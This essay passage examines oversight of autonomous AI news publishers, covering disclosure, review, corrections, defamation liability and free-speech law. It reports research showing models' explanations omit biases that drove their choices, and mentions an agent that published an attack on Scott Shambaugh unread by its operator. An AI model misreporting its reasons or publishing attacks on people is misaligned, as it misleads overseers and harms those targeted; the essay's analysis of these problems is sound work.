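### Whether to believe an agent's reasons

Redazione Zero discloses more than statistics. Every day, an agent writes an editorial explaining the site's choices, which few human newspapers do. The editorial may not give the site's actual reasons, because the agent writes it after others have gathered, selected and checked the stories. Unless it has their records, it can only infer why they made their choices. Even with complete records, it couldn't discuss a story that no agent had found.

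A model's explanation of its own choice can leave out what influenced it, as Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment, they gave models several example questions in which the right answer was always option A, then asked a new question. The models often switched to option A even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it. The researchers checked 426 explanations that supported an answer favoured by one of the biases they tested, and only one mentioned the bias.

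Models that write out their reasoning before answering have the same problem to a lesser degree. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked models questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Current models may do better. The questions were multiple choice with one correct answer, whereas an agent choosing the day's news could give respectable reasons for dozens of stories, which probably makes a false explanation harder to spot.

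An operator could run a similar test on a news agent by giving it the same 25 candidates in two different orders, asking for one story and a reason, and repeating this with many batches. If the agent keeps picking whatever is at the top and citing public importance, the order is influencing its choice and its stated reason leaves that out. The operator can test the influence of a sponsor's name or yesterday's headlines in the same way, by adding or removing one of them and checking whether the choice changes and whether the agent's explanation mentions it.

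The daily editorial can still be useful if readers treat it as a public commitment. If it says the site left out a strike because nothing new had happened, readers can check whether that was true and whether the site ran other stories that day with nothing new in them. Over a few months, researchers could test whether the reasons given in past editorials predict the next day's selection. If they don't, they are a poor account of how the site chooses stories, even if each one sounds sensible.

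### Gaming, unread pages and compulsion

Disclosure can help people manipulate an agent. If a publisher announces that it favours stories with official documents, a company that wants attention has a reason to file more of them. A propagandist can use a public list of sources to choose which sites to imitate or flood. Secrecy gives only limited protection, though, because anyone can send an agent a hundred differently worded press releases and see which ones it covers. Operators could publish the general rules immediately and the exact scoring formula a few months later, once they have replaced it. A list of court registers and established newspapers is also less risky to publish than one that includes every account on X that uses a certain hashtag.

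Most readers won't look at these disclosures. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 students sign up for an invented social network. Three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to hand over their first-born child as payment. The European Commission recognises this problem and rules out burying an AI label in terms of use, but it lets an outlet use those terms to identify whoever holds editorial responsibility.

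A disclosure can be useful even if very few people read it. A single researcher who compares the change logs of 50 sites could discover that they all stopped covering the courts after the same update, and a journalist could report it. This is a reason for publishers to put what readers need at once, such as a sponsor's interest in the subject, in a sentence beside the article, and everything else in a standard data file. A long page of prose about the outlet's values would not serve readers or researchers well.

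Making such disclosures compulsory would be harder to justify than requiring a label, at least in the United States. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised, partly because choosing what to print is an editorial judgement. A law requiring publishers to list the stories they had rejected would intrude on the same judgement, and a hostile government could use the list to punish an outlet for ignoring its announcements. That danger applies to human newsrooms too, and it is the best reason to keep records of rejected stories from officials unless a court orders their release. The danger is smaller when publishers name a model or date an update, because those details reveal little about any particular editorial decision.

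## Oversight and responsibility for what an agent publishes

A publisher can disclose everything about its agent and still run a false story about a named person. Someone has to be able to block such a story before publication, or correct or withdraw it afterwards. The options differ mainly in when that person intervenes.

| When | Form | What it catches | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
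| Before writing | Banned subjects | Every story on a risky subject | The good stories on that subject | Many stories fall on the boundary |
| Before writing | Limits on naming people | Harm to people who never sought attention | Some stories that hold people to account | Details identify the person anyway |
| At publication | A person approves each item | Most faults in a single article | Hours of reading, which cap the output | Attention slips, and patterns stay hidden |
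| At publication | A veto without editing | The worst articles | Nearly as much reading | Smaller errors go out |
| At publication | Automated checkers | Claims that don't match the sources | Little money, some good stories blocked | Checker and writer share blind spots |
| After publication | Complaints and corrections | Errors that someone reports | Time, including on baseless complaints | The damage comes first |
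| Over months | Topic audits and drift alarms | Neglected or overused topics | Logs and coding | They can't stop an article |

### Checks before an article appears

Redazione Zero's ban on crime and court reporting takes little effort to apply, because nobody has to weigh the facts about each defendant. But some stories are hard to classify, such as a bribery investigation into a mayor, which is both a political story and a crime story. If the site applies the ban strictly, it misses what may be the town's biggest story of the year, but applying it loosely exposes the mayor to the kind of error the ban is meant to prevent. The ban also does not protect a builder whom the site wrongly reports to be insolvent.

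Robichaud reviews every draft at *Journal Métro*, which can catch almost any fault in a single article and makes clear who approved it. But reviewers can become careless when drafts are usually good. Abu-Fadel reports that Nicholas De Leon considers the *Tucson Daily Brief*'s AI drafts on town hall meetings about 90% ready to publish. An editor who has found nothing wrong in the last 50 drafts may read the next one less closely, which psychologists call automation complacency.

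Reviewing articles one at a time also can't reveal a pattern, such as a site's lopsided coverage of one restaurant's inspections. A weekly count of stories by topic and by named person or business would help, and software could produce it at almost no cost.

Human involvement isn't enough without agreed standards. Jorge Rodriguez worked at Nota, a company that uses AI to produce local news, and acknowledged using information that others had produced. In *Jorge Rodriguez public statement* (2026), he writes that Nota was not a traditional newsroom and lacked clear editorial guidelines.

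Automated checkers are much cheaper than editors, but adding more of them helps less when their errors overlap. If each checker misses 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, two checkers would both miss only 1%. If their errors correlate at 0.56, as Hossain and colleagues found for three strong models, both would miss about 6%. A checker that compares an article with its source will approve a false claim that the writer copied accurately from it.

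### Complaints and corrections

Redazione Zero lets readers challenge an article and promises a response within 48 hours. Salmeri, rather than an agent, decides whether to correct or withdraw it. "The system writes, but it does not rule on its own conduct," he said. This division is sensible because an agent that judged complaints about its own work might repeat the mistake that caused them.

Human outlets set similar deadlines. Chequeado's *Updates and corrections policy* gives the Argentine fact-checking organisation at most 48 hours to review disputed content and, if necessary, publish a correction, which is a firmer commitment than a promise to respond.

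Even so, 48 hours is a long time for an outlet that can publish within minutes. If an article's traffic halves every 12 hours, about 94% of its readers will have seen it by then. The site could hide disputed articles while Salmeri investigates, but anyone could suppress an accurate story for two days by complaining. A compromise would be to hide only unsupported accusations against named people.

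Redazione Zero has published four corrections. It is hard to judge the site's accuracy from this without knowing the number of articles, complaints and readers, because a site with few readers may receive few complaints even if it makes many mistakes. One correction involved a misinterpreted fact-check. Either the site's own verification went wrong or an agent misunderstood a fact-check published elsewhere, and these problems would need different remedies.

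An operator can better estimate the error rate by having a person check a random sample of published articles. Reviewing 15 of 150 articles a week would catch only about a tenth of the errors, but after ten weeks the operator would have a rough estimate that didn't depend on who complained.

Readers also need to know when an article has changed. ProofPress gives each article a cryptographic hash, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Readers could use the hash to detect a silent edit, but not to tell whether either version was true. An operator can also withdraw accurate stories, as Merket did when startups asked him to, and a public list of withdrawals, with reasons, would expose this.

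Complaints rarely resolve omissions. A tenants' group may object that a site never covers evictions, but there is no article to correct. An audit of the site's topics could confirm the gap, but a drift alarm might miss it if the site has ignored evictions since its launch, because the alarm detects changes.

Alarms also have to be rare enough for people to take them seriously. A site that tests 20 topics every week therefore needs a strict threshold, which means it takes longer to detect real drift.

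Daily News has some of the data for an audit, because it scores every article's political leaning after publication. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the scores are partly a safeguard against editors' biases. Omar Billawala, who edits three Daily News papers, said that "your own bias creeps in". But these scores can't show what a paper leaves out unless the company compares the paper's topics with the material available to it.

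### Who answers for an article nobody read

No court appears to have ruled on a defamatory article that an agent wrote and published on a topic it chose, without anyone reading it first. The operator is the most obvious defendant, since nobody can sue a language model. Merket puts his byline on every RuntimeWire article because, as Kahn reports, he is responsible for them all. Salmeri says that the system makes the decisions and "the consequences are borne by me".

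Responsibility is less clear at Daily News, which attributes articles to desks, such as the business desk. Some of its papers show an editor's full or partial name at the bottom of the site. A person defamed by an article might sue the editor, the company or both. The company is the most likely defendant for the 11 papers without a local editor.

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. The law firm Thompson Coburn explains that this defence does not cover a platform's own content, so it offers less protection to a site that produces its own articles. The developer's liability is less settled. The Daily Record's *Courts test new frontier of defamation law as AI enters the mix* (2025) reports that legal experts think developers, platforms and users could all be liable, depending on how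 much people were involved.

In the best-known American ruling, a Georgia court rejected the radio host Mark Walters's defamation claim against OpenAI in May 2025. ChatGPT had invented an embezzlement accusation against Walters while a journalist was using it to research a real lawsuit. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) sets out the court's three reasons: a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the text as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he could not recover damages.

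An AI publisher would find it harder to use the first and third reasons. The journalist had seen repeated warnings and concluded that the accusation was false, whereas a news site presents its articles as fact to anyone who visits. A general notice that AI can make mistakes probably wouldn't change that.

The argument about fault could still help the operator. In the United States, a private person suing for defamation generally has to prove at least negligence, while a public figure has to prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?* says developers might argue that a model's invented statements don't result from human choice and so can't meet the actual malice standard. An operator who never read the article could make the same argument.

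If courts accepted that an operator who never read a story could not have published it with actual malice, operators would have a reason not to read stories about public figures. *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989) may limit this incentive, because the Supreme Court held that purposely avoiding the truth can prove actual malice, though failing to investigate does not by itself. A site designed so that nobody sees an accusation before publication might count as purposeful avoidance. However, the newspaper in that case had ignored specific evidence, including a tape recording it could have listened to.

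In England, publishing an agent's article unread could weaken the operator's defence against a libel claim. Claimants don't have to prove fault, though they must show serious harm to their reputation. One defence requires a reasonable belief that publication was in the public interest, and it is hard to see who could have held that belief if nobody had read the article. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) found no UK judgment on AI-generated libel as of November 2025. Tedone considers it unresolved who counts as the publisher of an AI-generated statement. This question is harder to answer for a chatbot's reply than for an article on an operator's own site.

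More recent rulings have gone against a developer. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that a Delaware judge allowed Robby Starbuck to pursue a claim that Google's Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault. The decision only lets the case proceed. Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model, and he says he learned this from the chatbot. The judge declined to reject this theory before the parties had exchanged evidence. Google's internal records would be much better evidence of deliberate bias than the chatbot's account.

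MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that Google is contesting a German court ruling that held it liable for false claims in AI Overviews, its summaries of search results. AI Overviews are more like an AI publisher's articles than private chats are, because Google shows them to people who only ran a search.

Suing a small site's operator is no use if it has disappeared, so a large distributor may end up defending the site's mistake. BNN Breaking, a news site that used a chatbot to paraphrase other outlets' work, put the Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning's photograph on a story about someone else's trial for alleged sexual misconduct. Microsoft's MSN portal carried the article for several hours. According to MediaPost's *AI Garages*, Fanning filed a defamation suit that involves Microsoft, and BNN Breaking has since gone offline.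 In the United States, Section 230 would probably protect a distributor in Microsoft's position.

In July 2026, Delaware officials proposed a legal structure called the AIC, which would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. This could further complicate the operator's position, because an AI publisher set up this way could itself be the defendant. A person it defamed could then sue the publisher, but not necessarily anyone with money or the power to stop the agent.

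### Whether AI output is protected speech

The First Amendment limits what an American government can demand of a publisher. If it doesn't cover an agent's articles, officials would have much more freedom to dictate an AI publisher's topics.

The main early ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide sued the company whose companion chatbot he had been using. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the claim. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

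The judge did not rule out that the chatbot's output was speech. She also held that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, as Dobson Santiago (2026) explains in *The Listener's First Amendment*. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* criticises her First Amendment analysis as cursory.

Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* said in July 2026 that courts had still given no definitive guidance on the question. OpenAI is relying on the First Amendment in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow is contesting that defence.

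Those who deny that a language model's output is protected speech argue that the model has no intention to communicate. The digital-rights group EFF replies that this overlooks the choices of the people who build and use chatbots. Dobson Santiago thinks courts should consider the audience's rights instead. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people request delivery of foreign communist propaganda. The recipients had rights of their own, even though the foreign governments that sent it might have had none. On this view, someone could have a right to read an AI publisher's articles even if no person had chosen them.

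An AI publisher has a better claim to First Amendment protection than a companion chatbot, because a person decided to run a publication and usually wrote rules for it. It is less certain that the choice of topics is protected. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform's owners make an expressive choice when they let a language model decide which posts are hateful, and the same doubt applies to an operator who lets a model choose the news. Salmeri could cite Redazione Zero's charter as his own editorial choice, but an operator whose only instruction was to publish something interesting would have a weaker argument.

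An August 2026 ruling seems to leave an agent's choice of topics more open to regulation. According to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), a federal court in San Jose held that the First Amendment protects blocking speech but not recommending it. Techdirt considers the decision badly wrong. The case concerned large technology companies, and a site that publishes its own articles does more than recommend other people's. But if other courts adopted the distinction, governments might try to regulate an agent's selection of stories separately from the stories themselves.

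Protection wouldn't excuse defamation. Newspapers have First Amendment rights and still lose libel cases, and the Georgia court applied ordinary defamation law to ChatGPT.

### A responsible person or a free press

Supporters of human control argue that publication at scale needs a named person who can stop it. At a newspaper, a reporter, an editor or a lawyer can object to a story before it runs. With an autonomous agent, nobody can do this unless the operator appoints someone. The civil-society group Derechos Digitales (2025) asks what journalism sacrifices when algorithmic decisions replace human discretion. Merket accepts personal responsibility for any faulty story, saying "it is my problem to fix".

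The power to stop an agent is of little use if nobody uses it in time. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had an operator, who denied reading the post before it appeared and afterwards only told the agent to be more professional. Even a conscientious operator has to sleep, and at RuntimeWire's early average of 21 articles a day, about seven would appear during an eight-hour night. The site could hold accusations against named people until the operator can review them in the morning, and publish everything else immediately.

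Opponents worry about who would enforce human control. EFF warns that without First Amendment protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, likewise prefers treating AI output as speech to letting officials decide what an AI may produce. An official who could order an AI publisher to balance its topics could call coverage of a corruption scandal excessive. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Recursive Press Freedom as the Capacity to Control and Learn from Mistakes* suggests a way to reconcile the two concerns by defining press freedom to include the press's ability to control and learn from its own errors. On that definition, an outlet that can't stop or investigate its agent would lack some press freedom, even without government interference.

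A common reply to the press-freedom objection is that the law can regulate the publishing process without restricting the choice of subject. It could require a contact address, a working way to halt publication, a deadline for complaints, and records that a court can order the outlet to produce. Such requirements would apply equally to a site about football and one about police misconduct. The reply seems right about these rules, since they would also have helped in several of the cases above.

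Mandatory review can change an outlet's agenda even if the law applies to every topic equally. An agent might write 30 articles a day, 20 of which name someone. If the law requires a person to spend 15 minutes checking each of those 20, an editor with two hours a day can clear only eight. Those eight appear alongside the ten that name nobody, so the share of articles that name someone falls from 67% to 44%. Coverage of officials' conduct would shrink more than coverage of the weather.

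Topic audits raise a similar problem, since someone has to decide what counts as too little coverage. An outlet can make that judgement about itself, but a regulator that did so would be supervising which topics the outlet covers. A safer rule would only require the outlet to carry out audits, and would let it decide how to respond to the results.

Press councils supervise publishers without state involvement, but most are voluntary, so an AI publisher that doesn't join one usually doesn't have to follow its code. Impress, a British press regulator, told publishers in its 2023 code to use human editorial oversight to reduce the risk of publishing false AI-generated content.

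Platforms control much of the traffic to websites, so they can put pressure on sites that don't belong to a council. In March 2024, Google banned "scaled content abuse" from its search results, which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or software write them. Google's policies for news also call for clear bylines, contact details and information about the publisher. These rules would favour a site that names its operator, but they don't require a person to read each story or a site to cover a fair range of subjects.

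The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* describes some news organisations where journalists use AI with no formal policy, often for lack of resources, and others with written principles, committees and human review.

Some experimenters object to heavy review because, if an editor fixes or rejects whatever looks odd, nobody learns what the agent would have published. When the Italian newspaper *Il Foglio* produced an AI-written edition in 2025, its staff supplied the themes and started again when an article had too many mistakes. In an interview carried by SpaceDaily, the newspaper said it left small errors in because "we also want to understand what the limits are". Leaving errors in is reasonable for a clumsy sentence in a labelled experiment, but not for a false claim about a living person.

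Researchers can usually study an agent's choices without publishing all of them. The software can save the agent's selection and first draft before anyone intervenes, and record each veto with its reason. Anthropic's plan to veto Claude Opus 3's essays only for strong reasons, and never edit them, would also preserve most of the evidence of what the model chose to write. The vetoes should stay out of the agent's context, though, because an agent that can see which stories a person rejected may stop choosing similar ones, and its later choices will then partly reflect the reviewer's taste.
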